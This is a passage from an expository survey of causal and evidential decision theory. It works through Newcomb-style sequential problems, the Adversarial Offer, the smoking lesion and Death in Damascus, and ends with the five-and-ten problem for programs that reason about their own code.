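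He now chooses whether to take one box or both, knowing how he will bet. Taking both yields $25 whatever the predictor foresaw. Taking one yields $125 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing and −$75 if not. If q is his probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, taking one box is worth 125q − 75(1 − q), or 200q − 75, which is more than 25 when q is above one half. Under CDT he should therefore take one box if he thinks the predictor probably foresaw that, and both if he thinks it probably did not. Either way, he carries out a plan he knows is $50 worse than another. If he takes both boxes, the comparison doesn't require probabilities. He ends up with $25 when one box and a "wrong" bet would have brought him $75, as Weirich (2015) points out in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

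An evidentialist has no such conflict. With the same predictor, she values the four plans, in the order of the table, at $123, $75, $25 and −$23, so she would plan to take one box and bet "right". If she chooses step by step, she foresees that she will bet "right", compares $123 for one box with $25 for both, and makes the same choices. Unless the predictor has made a mistake, she leaves with $125.

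### From one choice to a sequence

Ahmed uses the example against causalists' usual defence of two-boxing, which is that a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. This defence relies on the principle that an agent should not choose an act if he knows that some identifiable alternative would leave him better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences, on which an agent should not make a sequence of choices if he knows in advance that some identifiable alternative sequence would leave him better off. CDT violates the sequential principle in Newcomb Insurance. Ahmed concludes that causalists have no good reason to rely on the principle for single choices either.

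The evidentialist violates the sequential principle too. Her plan pays $50 less than taking both boxes and betting "wrong", whichever forecast the predictor made. This is consistent with her view, because she already rejects comparisons that hold the forecast fixed when her choice is evidence of it. Ahmed only has to show that causalists who accept such comparisons for a single choice must also accept them for a pair of choices.

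Schwarz answers in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that there is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Under the principle for single choices, an agent should make the most of his situation, in which he controls only his present act. He should treat his later acts like someone else's. When both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, neither could have brought about the better result alone, so missing that result is no criticism of either player's choice. Weirich similarly distinguishes an agent's direct control over the options in front of him from his indirect control over a sequence, and concludes that we should judge the sequence by judging each choice in it.

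Two-boxers could also defend their choice without the principle that Ahmed wants to extend. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the dominance principle behind the standard case for two-boxing is false even for single choices. They defend two-boxing with a different principle, which connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

The point about control is enough to block Ahmed's inference, but the result is still strange. Players in a prisoner's dilemma usually want different things, whereas this agent wants the same total winnings at both steps. Schwarz acknowledges the oddity: if the agent chose his boxes and his bet at the same moment, CDT would rule out betting "right", but if he bets a minute later, CDT requires it. Schwarz explains that someone who makes both choices at once controls both, while someone who makes them in turn does not. If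 an agent who chooses in turn evaluates whole plans anyway, he is assuming control that he lacks.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, explains the trouble differently. He argues that while an agent is choosing an act, CDT ignores what the act indicates about matters it cannot affect, but CDT has to take this into account in the agent's later decisions. *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes the general mechanism. Whenever an act's causal and evidential values differ, a causalist will value a bet differently depending on whether he places it together with the act or immediately afterwards. Suppose the agent in Newcomb Insurance initially thinks both forecasts equally likely. If he could choose the boxes and the bet together, he would value both boxes with a "wrong" bet at $75, and both boxes with a "right" bet at $25. Once he has taken both boxes, the "right" bet still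 leaves him with $25, but the "wrong" bet now leaves him with an expected loss of $23.

Schwarz denies that the causalist must change his mind in this way. If the causalist knows from the start that he will take one box, he also knows that a "right" bet will probably win, so he expects $125 from taking one box and betting "right". He may wish, before and after, that he could take both boxes and bet "wrong" for $175. But changing only the first choice would get him $25, and changing only the second would get him $75, so he has nothing to regret about either choice by itself.

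### Staying undecided or tossing a coin

This answer depends on a particular version of CDT. Schwarz thinks a choice must have the highest expected utility by the agent's probabilities at the time of choosing, which already reflect the evidence from the agent's own inclination. A choice that meets this condition is stable or, in Jeffrey's term, ratifiable.

If the agent chooses among whole plans, none of the four is stable. If he leans towards one-boxing, he should think that the predictor foresaw it, and then taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks best. If he leans towards two-boxing, taking one box and betting "wrong" looks best. The only stable state is to be perfectly undecided between these two plans. Schwarz first assumes that the predictor can foresee this indecision but not what the agent will end up doing, so its forecast is only a guess. The four outcomes of the two plans are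 then equally likely and average $75.

If he chooses step by step, there are three stable states:

| Attitude to the boxes | Bet he will then make | What he expects to win |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on one box | "Right" | $125 |
| Settled on both boxes | "Right" | $25 |
| Perfectly undecided | "Wrong" | $75 |

An undecided agent bets "wrong" because the predictor could only guess at his choice, and the "wrong" bet has the better odds. His attitude then matches the one he would have taken towards the plans. The conflict would disappear if CDT required him to stay undecided, but Schwarz thinks he should settle into the best of the stable states, taking one box and betting "right". His attitude then differs from the one that was stable for plans, but he expects $125 instead of $75, so the conflict has not cost him anything.

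The conflict is sharper if the agent may let a fair coin choose the boxes and the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. He now has a definite, stable plan, which is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". But on Schwarz's version of CDT, if he chooses step by step, he should take one box and bet "right". He should therefore carry out a plan he could not rationally adopt instead of the only one he could.

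The conflict is milder if the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, because betting "right" is then better even for an undecided agent. If he chooses among plans, he should be sure that he will bet "right" but undecided about the boxes. If he chooses step by step, he should make the same bet but settle on one box.

### Taking a sure loss

In Newcomb Insurance a causalist always expects to make money. Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, changes the amounts so that he can lose. The transparent box now holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and otherwise a debt of $50 that the agent must pay. The bets are the same as before:

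| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the causalist thinks the two forecasts are equally likely when he chooses how many boxes to take. He knows that he will bet "right", so he values one box at −$25 and both boxes at −$15. He takes both and is certain to lose $15, although he could have guaranteed himself a gain of $25.

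Spencer is a critic of CDT, but he sees nothing irrational in this. He treats the problem as a game between the agent's earlier self, who chooses the boxes, and his later self, who places the bet. With a 90% reliable predictor, the plans have the following values:

| | Later self bets "right" | Later self bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | Earlier −$25, later $55 | Earlier $25, later $25 |
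| Earlier self takes both | Earlier −$15, later −$15 | Earlier $35, later −$45 |

By his own figures, the earlier self does $10 better by taking both boxes, whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting "right", whatever the earlier self did. Together, these choices are worse for both than taking one box and betting "wrong", so the two selves are in a prisoner's dilemma. They want the same money, but they give the forecasts different probabilities because only the later self can use the choice of boxes as evidence. This makes the comparison with separate players less strained than it first seemed, but it also supports Ahmed's diagnosis of the source of the trouble.

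### The Adversarial Offer

A causalist can also lose money, on average, in a single choice. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. The buyer and seller both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer has no coin or other random device that she cannot predict.

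Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing anything. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar and loses 25 cents, so an evidentialist buys nothing.

A causalist cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he asks how likely each box is to contain money before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy the first and the second box, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Then:

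- P(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂
- P(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. By CDT's formula, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys a box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can say that the predictor gave him a poor choice and he made the best of it, but the buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't say this, because he can walk away with all of his money. The seller also profits from buyers who follow CDT, so she has a reason to look for them, whereas nobody gains by offering people Newcomb's problem.

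### Paying to avoid the offer

A causalist may reject an objection based on expected loss, because he and the evidentialist calculate expectations differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that turns the example into a Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of transactions that an agent accepts one by one, although together they guarantee him a loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will not make the offer if he pays her 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay this fee, and he cannot commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday.

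He could refuse to pay on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and lose nothing. But he knows that he follows CDT and will buy a box if he gets the chance. On Monday he thinks that whatever box he buys will have only a 25% chance of holding the money, so he expects to lose $0.25 on average if he faces the offer. He pays the fee because it is smaller than that expected loss.

His Monday reasoning is hard to fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidentialist who knew she would become a causalist overnight would also pay. On Monday he treats his future purchase as evidence of what the box contains, as he would a stranger's purchase, but on Tuesday, when he is choosing whether to buy, he does not.

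An evidentialist who pays not to look inside the box cannot object to changes of mind as such. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this, but they point out that the causalist's change of mind costs him a sure 20 cents and that nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain it. In the earlier reversals, either the predictor made its prediction or the agent saw the money between the two decisions. Here the seller made her prediction before both decisions, and the buyer learns nothing new between them. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that philosophers still do not know how much a theory's record over several decisions should count. For anyone who thinks it should not count at all, the offer without the fee is still an objection to causal decision theory.

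Spencer has a similar example that he does hold against CDT. An agent can enter a room that pays $35, or another where he may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together contain $100. If a predictor expected him to take one of the boxes, it put the whole $100 in the other. If it expected him to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. The causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box has a value of at least $50, which is more than the envelope's $40. A causalist in the second room therefore takes a box, which is nearly always empty. Since he can foresee this, he chooses the room with $35. Spencer holds that a perfectly rational agent would always prefer a decision that offers a sure $40 to one that can only yield $35. He thinks the causalist is right to protect himself from his own later choice, but that a rational agent would never need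 to.

The defence that worked for the insurance problems fails here. If the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, his earlier and later selves both value each box at $50 and the envelope at $40. Both selves value everything in the second room above the $35, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The buyer on Monday is in the same position. If he thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box, each box is worth 50 cents to him by CDT's formula, buying nothing is worth zero, and the plan he carries out is worth −20 cents.

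### Can the buyer escape?

The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens a causalist's possible claim that nobody can predict him well enough to make the offer. A causalist always buys a box, so a seller who guesses at random which one he will buy is right half the time. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she predicts he won't buy. The buyer thinks that at least one box is worth $1.05 or more, so he pays his dollar. He gets an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program that makes no random choices, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026)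 raises the possibility that problems like the Adversarial Offer are unrealisable, but leaves the question open.

Tossing a coin would help the buyer if the seller could not predict how it would land. She would then be wrong half the time, and he would make 50 cents on average. But orthodox CDT never requires him to toss a coin, since its formula never values the toss above the better of the two boxes. A causalist who breaks ties alphabetically still loses. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so CDT would rule it out.

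Some causalists might say that their theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this defense to objecting that a car was tested underwater. They doubt that many decision theorists will want to use it, because the offer so closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits.

Other replies change the theory. In one, the buyer follows the policy he would have committed himself to before Monday. He would then refuse to pay the fee, because refusing and buying nothing leaves him 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller predicted. But by CDT's formula, the best policy still includes buying a box, so he saves 20 cents on Monday and loses an average of 25 cents on Tuesday. This reply also makes too much depend on where a problem begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday,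 and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have committed himself to before his first decision, he takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would come after the prediction, and he might take both.

A more promising change lets the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. The first box is probably empty on some sets and the second on others, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every set. But in the Adversarial Offer, on each set, at least one box is a good buy, and he knows this when he turns both down.

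Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the example is devastating for CDT in its orthodox form. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the example relies on the probabilities the buyer had before he started to deliberate. On Schwarz's version of CDT, buying a box is not rational. If the buyer settles on one box, the other looks better, and if he settles on buying neither, both look like good buys. Andy Egan's case of a button that kills psychopaths is unstable in a similar way. The buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an evidentialist and has no reason to pay on Monday.

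If she can foresee it, the buyer has no stable option and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz is inclined to think that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, though he also finds it understandable to say that rationality then gives no verdict. CDT does not license the purchase in either case, and someone who pays 20 cents because he expects to buy a box anyway is protecting himself from a foolish choice. On this view, CDT does not recommend a sure loss, but it gives the buyer little help on Tuesday, whereas evidential decision theory recommends keeping the dollar.

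Schwarz finds one of Gallow's examples more puzzling, because CDT does give definite advice at the step that costs money. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices and put nothing in the box it expects him to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose he has taken A. If the predictor expected him to keep it, A is worth nothing and B is worth $100. If it expected him to swap, A contains the debt and B is worth nothing. Either way, B is worth $100 more than A, so CDT recommends paying $60 to swap. The same reasoning applies if he starts with B or C. A causalist therefore nearly always ends up $60 poorer, while an evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even.

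Gallow regards this as a tragedy of the commons between the agent's earlier and later selves, and does not think it shows that either choice is irrational. Schwarz disagrees, because he thinks no such tragedy can arise between agents with a common aim, and both selves care only about the agent's total winnings. He compares the game to Newcomb's problem instead. If a causalist and an evidentialist both take box A, the predictor will usually have put a debt in the causalist's box and nothing in the evidentialist's, so it has treated the causalist less favourably. But it gave him the debt only because it foresaw that he would pay to get rid of it.

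## Agents that can foresee their own choice

The causalist who pays $60 to swap Gallow's boxes can work out beforehand that he will do so. An agent who knows her beliefs, her desires and the decision theory she follows can often foresee her choice in this way. If a predictor relied on the same facts about her, foreseeing her choice also gives her evidence about what the predictor did. Some philosophers have argued that an agent who knows herself well enough learns nothing more from her act, so EDT and CDT agree. But self-knowledge can also give a causalist a reason to choose differently as soon as he is sure of his choice, and an agent who is certain what she will do may be unable to evaluate the alternatives.

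### The smoking lesion

The tickle defence arose from cases like Skyrms's smoking lesion. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance of the cancer, and smoking does no harm. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000, so the stakes are the same as in Newcomb's problem.

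Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. The agent has a 10.8% chance of avoiding cancer if she smokes and an 89.2% chance if she abstains. Under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $892,000, so she should abstain. Under CDT, she should smoke, because smoking gains her $1,000 whether or not she has the lesion.

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and point out that even a causalist treats the two problems differently when he can bind himself early enough. He would gladly bind himself to one-boxing before the predictor examined him, but he would never bind himself to abstain, because that would not remove the lesion. (FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, since a predictor models the agent's decision and a lesion does not.)

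The tickle defence gives an evidentialist a different reason to smoke. Eells assumed that the lesion can affect a rational person's choice only by affecting her beliefs and desires. Let C stand for having the lesion, A for smoking, and T for a full description of her beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps. Among people whose beliefs and desires fit T, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it:

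P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

If the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, T has probability 1 for her and drops out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C)

If one thing is no evidence for another, then the second is no evidence for the first, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion or the cancer, so she can enjoy it.

The name comes from an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's little finger tickles if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether it tickles, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. Agents can't count on such a tickle, but Eells thought a rational agent always has a "metatickle", which is her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. This is why he thought she should take both boxes.

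An evidentialist who accepts this argument in general will therefore smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but will also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and give up the million. That suits someone who already thought two-boxing was right and wanted EDT to recommend it, but not someone who became an evidentialist because one-boxers end up richer.

Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He thought this did little to defend EDT, because a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know their own minds. Huttegger (2023) replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that CDT is demanding too, since a causalist has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, which is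 reasonable, but EDT still advises a smoker who can't tell what her own desires are to give up a harmless pleasure.

### Judging an act after deciding on it

Jeffrey looked for the missing evidence in the agent's decision instead of its causes. He held that she acts on the probabilities and desires she has at the end of deliberation, so she should judge her options as she will judge them once she has decided. This is the idea behind ratifiability. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, states the causalist's version with a formula:

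U(B | δA) = Σ P(K | δA) · u(B, K)

Here δA is the agent's final decision to perform A, and U(B | δA) is the value of performing B after deciding on A. The act A is ratifiable if U(A | δA) is at least as high as U(B | δA) for every alternative B.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has decided on one box, and the predictor is 99% reliable about decisions. The million is then 99% likely to be there. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

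The calculation assumes that she could decide on one box and then take both without the predictor having foreseen it. If the predictor would have foreseen even a last-minute change of mind, an evidentialist can still prefer one box after deciding on it. For the same reason, ratifiability couldn't help the woman with the blackmail letter.

Requiring people to choose only ratifiable acts can also lead them to the wrong act. Joyce discusses an example of Anil Gupta's in which a person can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined to choose cigars would be a little better off with cigarettes, and people inclined to choose cigarettes would be a little better off with cigars. Both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they smoked. Not smoking is the only ratifiable option, but someone with a strong urge to smoke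 has good reason to think that not smoking would be disastrous for her. Joyce thinks it would be crazy for her to choose that option merely because it is ratifiable.

### Deliberating step by step

Neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained in much detail how an agent acquires the self-knowledge their arguments require. Skyrms tried to model the process. His agent starts by assigning some probability to her taking both boxes, works out which act now looks better, and becomes a little more confident that she will perform it. Her new confidence is evidence about the prediction, so she revises her other probabilities and calculates again.

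An evidentialist's choice depends on how much more probable the million is given one-boxing than given two-boxing. With the usual sums, one-boxing looks better when the difference is more than 0.001. Skyrms represented Eells's idea by assuming that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act.

Suppose she starts out undecided, with a gap of 0.98. One-boxing looks much better, so she becomes more confident that she will take one box, and the gap shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good, and her confidence stops changing. Becoming surer of one-boxing would make two-boxing look better, and becoming less sure would make one-boxing look better, so she remains almost certain that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She settles on both boxes only if she started out nearly certain that she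 would take both.

Eells replied that an agent may feel an urgency to decide, which would push her out of this indecision. Huttegger objects that an agent's tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not part of her preferences among the outcomes. Adding it produces a new decision theory and doesn't show that EDT agrees with CDT.

Huttegger instead changes Skyrms's assumption about the gap. In his model, the gap closes because the agent is learning about herself, whether or not she is getting closer to a decision. When the two acts look equally good, she keeps thinking, because her act would still be evidence about the million and she may have more to learn. She may lean towards one box for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing starts to look better, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. Depending on the model's details, she may end up thinking that the million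 has an even chance of being there or that it is certainly missing, but she takes both boxes either way.

Huttegger allows that deliberation may not close the gap when an agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out by thinking. He says that she then doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", by which he means choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He grants that this isn't obviously irrational, though he thinks it leaves her in an uncomfortable position. Her belief about the predictor also seems quite sensible if it has scanned her brain. The reconciliation works for agents who know themselves about as well as the predictor knows them, but the usual story gives a player little reason to think that she is one of them.

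### Death in Damascus

Even for agents with complete self-knowledge, the method depends on the fact that two-boxing in Newcomb's problem pays more whatever is in the box. Because of this, once the act is no longer evidence, the agent doesn't need to know how likely the million is. In Gibbard and Harper's case of Death in Damascus, the better choice depends on which city Death is in, so the agent does need to know how likely each possibility is.

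In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written the place of their appointment in his book, and he reliably predicts where she will be. Surviving is worth 10 to her, dying is worth 0, and the journey subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
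| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death is 99% reliable. An evidentialist expects to die whether she stays or flees, so she stays to avoid the journey. Staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to her, and fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9.

A causalist can't settle on either city, because once he chooses one, he expects Death to be there and the other looks better. If d is his probability that Death will go to Aleppo, staying in Damascus is worth 10d and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 9 − 10d. The two are equally good when d is 0.45, which happens when he thinks he is about 45% likely to flee. (Khan gives 47.4%, but these payoffs and a 99% reliability give 44.9%.) On Joyce's view, every option is then permissible, but if the causalist has a suitable chance device, using it to flee with 44.9% probability is the only choice he would not want to change afterward.

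Khan applies Huttegger's method to see whether an evidentialist who deliberates reaches the same result. At first, Tereza's probability that Death will go to Aleppo is 0.01 if she stays and 0.99 if she flees. As she learns about herself, the two probabilities converge, but Huttegger's model doesn't determine where they meet. She should flee if they meet below 0.45 and stay if they meet above it.

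Khan thinks it plausible that the two probabilities would meet halfway, since Death is equally reliable about both choices. They then meet at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing is worth 4, so Tereza stays. If the probabilities always meet halfway, deliberation can never change an evidentialist's advice in this problem, because EDT favours staying when the two probabilities add up to more than 0.9, and moving each towards the middle by the same amount leaves their sum unchanged.

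The agent would agree with the causalist only if her two probabilities met at exactly 0.45 at a moment when she was exactly 44.9% likely to flee. Khan concedes that some paths of deliberation would lead there but thinks a reconciliation that depends on them is contrived. Khan's proof covers a wide range of problems with two acts and two states in which each act looks worse once the agent has decided on it. In these problems, learning that one's act is no evidence about the world does not settle what to do.

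### The button that kills psychopaths

Egan used a similar problem as a counterexample to CDT. Arntzenius gives figures for a version in which Johnny has a button that would kill every psychopath. Johnny would like a world without psychopaths, but he may be one himself, and he doesn't want to die.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Don't push | 0 | 0 |

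Johnny thinks he is only 1% likely to be a psychopath. But he also thinks that people who would push such a button are 90% likely to be psychopaths, and that people who wouldn't push it never are. Under EDT, pushing is worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, so he should leave the button alone. CDT's formula uses whatever probability he now gives to being a psychopath, which depends on how likely he thinks he is to push:

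| Johnny's probability of pushing | His probability of being a psychopath | Causal value of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.1%, as at first | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100% | 90% | −89 |
| 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 10/99, or about 10.1% | 1/11, or about 9.1% | 0 |

At first, CDT favours pushing. Once Johnny is sure that he will push, it favours leaving the button alone, and once he is sure that he will leave it alone, it favours pushing. Pushing and not pushing have the same value when his probability of being a psychopath is 1/11, since 1/11 × 100 equals 10/11 × 10. For his probability to be 1/11, he must be 10/99 likely to push. (Arntzenius prints slightly different figures for the last row, and −80 instead of −89, but the ones here follow from his utilities.)

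Egan takes CDT to recommend pushing and thinks most people can see that pushing is a mistake. Arntzenius has no strong intuition about the case. He can imagine a causalist saying, as in Newcomb's problem, that pushing is only evidence that Johnny is a psychopath, and that he should ignore this evidence. Arntzenius objects instead that Johnny can foresee regretting whatever he decides. He thinks a rational person should never be in this position, and calls this principle Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing.

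Arntzenius's solution is to let Johnny change his mind gradually. When Johnny finds that pushing looks better, he becomes slightly more confident that he will push, and so slightly more worried that he is a psychopath. He continues until his probability of pushing is 10/99, where CDT gives him no reason to raise or lower it. If there are finitely many acts and situations, and the agent revises probabilities without sudden jumps, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such resting point exists. Where there are several, Arntzenius thinks that an ideally rational person is at a resting point with the highest utility.

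This doesn't settle whether Johnny should push. Arntzenius thinks decision theory evaluates only people's confidence that they will perform each act, not the acts themselves, which he admits is "odd, to say the least". He considers saying instead that Johnny should leave the choice to a chance device. But people rarely have one available, and if Johnny had one, he would face a different problem with many more options.

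Joyce also thinks that Johnny should reason his way to the resting point, but he holds that CDT already requires this without amendment. He compares someone who acts on his first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card, although she could look without penalty. The player ignores evidence about what her act is likely to cause. Johnny does the same if he pushes as soon as he gets the figure of 8.9, because finding that he wants to push is evidence about whether he is a psychopath.

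At the resting point, pushing and not pushing have the same value, so on Joyce's view Johnny may do either, or toss a coin. He will regret whichever he does, but Joyce doesn't think this rules out either act. Regret after pushing would be justified only if Johnny were a psychopath, and while he is undecided he thinks this is only 1/11 likely. Regret after leaving the button alone would be justified if he were not a psychopath, which is 10/11 likely, but that mistake would be only a tenth as bad. The formula for expected utility already takes both regrets into account, and Joyce thinks that any further adjustment for them would be double counting.

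Joyce concentrates on another of Egan's cases, in which a brain lesion makes a tyrant's would-be assassins bold but spoils their aim. He holds that shooting is permissible even if nearly everyone who shoots misses and makes things worse. He suspects that those who disagree give too much weight to the status quo. Some of those who disagree become less comfortable with doing nothing if the tyrant is on his way to murder ten people.

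Anyone who shares Egan's view of the button will be dissatisfied with both answers, since neither requires Johnny to leave it alone. Nine in ten people who push it die. A causalist can reply that he ignores the same sort of statistic when he takes both boxes. But in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing still looks best to him after he has decided on it, whereas Johnny would change his mind about pushing if he had another moment to think. Joyce answers that Johnny can't have the evidence his final decision will give him until it is too late to use it.

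EDT stably gives the answer most people want here, as long as the evidence that pushing would provide stays the same while Johnny deliberates. Arntzenius points out that if deliberation can change the strength of this evidence, as Jeffrey and defenders of the tickle defence suppose, an evidentialist may also regret her decision as soon as she makes it.

### When an agent is certain what it will do

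The evidentialist's formula does not define a value for an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because it would have to divide by that act's probability, which is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that EDT recommends one-boxing provided that the agent is not already certain that she will take both boxes.

People are rarely so certain about their own choices, but a computer program that can read its own code might be. Soares and Fallenstein observe that, in a deterministic world, an accurate enough description of the agent and its surroundings assigns zero probability to every act the agent won't perform.

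One repair is to leave the agent slightly uncertain of what it will do. The formula then gives an answer, but it may be a bad one. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent is almost certain to take a poor option, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had disrupted its circuits. If it supposes that it takes the best option, it should infer that it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset. EDT may therefore rank the best option below the poor one. Like the smoker, the agent is judging an act partly by what the act would reveal about its cause.

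Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids the division by zero because its formula uses the unconditional probability of each causal situation. An agent who is certain that he will take the poor option can still ask what the other would bring about. But Soares and Fallenstein think that CDT also has trouble when the agent is a computer program. Its formula treats the act as a single event that the agent can change while everything before it stays the same, whereas a machine's act is produced by many transistors. If some acts require more computation and might overheat the machine, a model that leaves out the transistors may not account for that risk.

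### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* describes a program that reasons about itself by proof instead of probability and makes a much simpler mistake. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. Its proofs can use its own code and the fact that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It searches for a limited time for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

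One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". In formal logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program will find it and take the $5.
2. The program then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
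3. So if P has a proof, P is true.
4. The program can establish this for itself by reasoning about its own code.
5. According to Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
6. So the program proves P and takes the $5.

If the program searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, so more searching can't correct the mistake. The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and the proof is correct only because the program rejects the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this a "spurious proof". The bias towards $5 comes from how the program uses the proofs it finds. A program that acted on the first proof it found about both bills could take either one, depending on its search order.

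A little uncertainty doesn't reliably solve this problem either. A stronger remedy is to make the program actually take each bill with some small probability. It then can't prove that it never takes the $10, and if it plays often enough, it can see what happens when it does. But it will sometimes take the $5 for no good reason.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes another repair, in which the agent defies any proof that it will take a particular act. If it proves that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10. This blocks the argument for the $5. The agent knows that taking the $10 would bring $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 would bring $0, the two results together would prove that it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, making its conclusion false. An agent whose reasoning is sound can therefore never find such a proof.

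The rule keeps the program's reasoning from leading it to reject the $10, but it doesn't explain what "if I took the other bill" should mean. If the program's code determines its choice, taking the other bill is logically impossible, and *Embedded Agency* points out that most existing accounts of "what would happen if" don't cover impossible cases. FDT also needs an account that does. People take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody can yet say exactly how they reason about taking the other bill.

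### Predicting a choice while making it

Skyrms, Huttegger, Arntzenius and Joyce all let an agent assign a probability to her own act while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are among those who deny that this makes sense. Philosophers describe this as a dispute over whether deliberation "crowds out" prediction.

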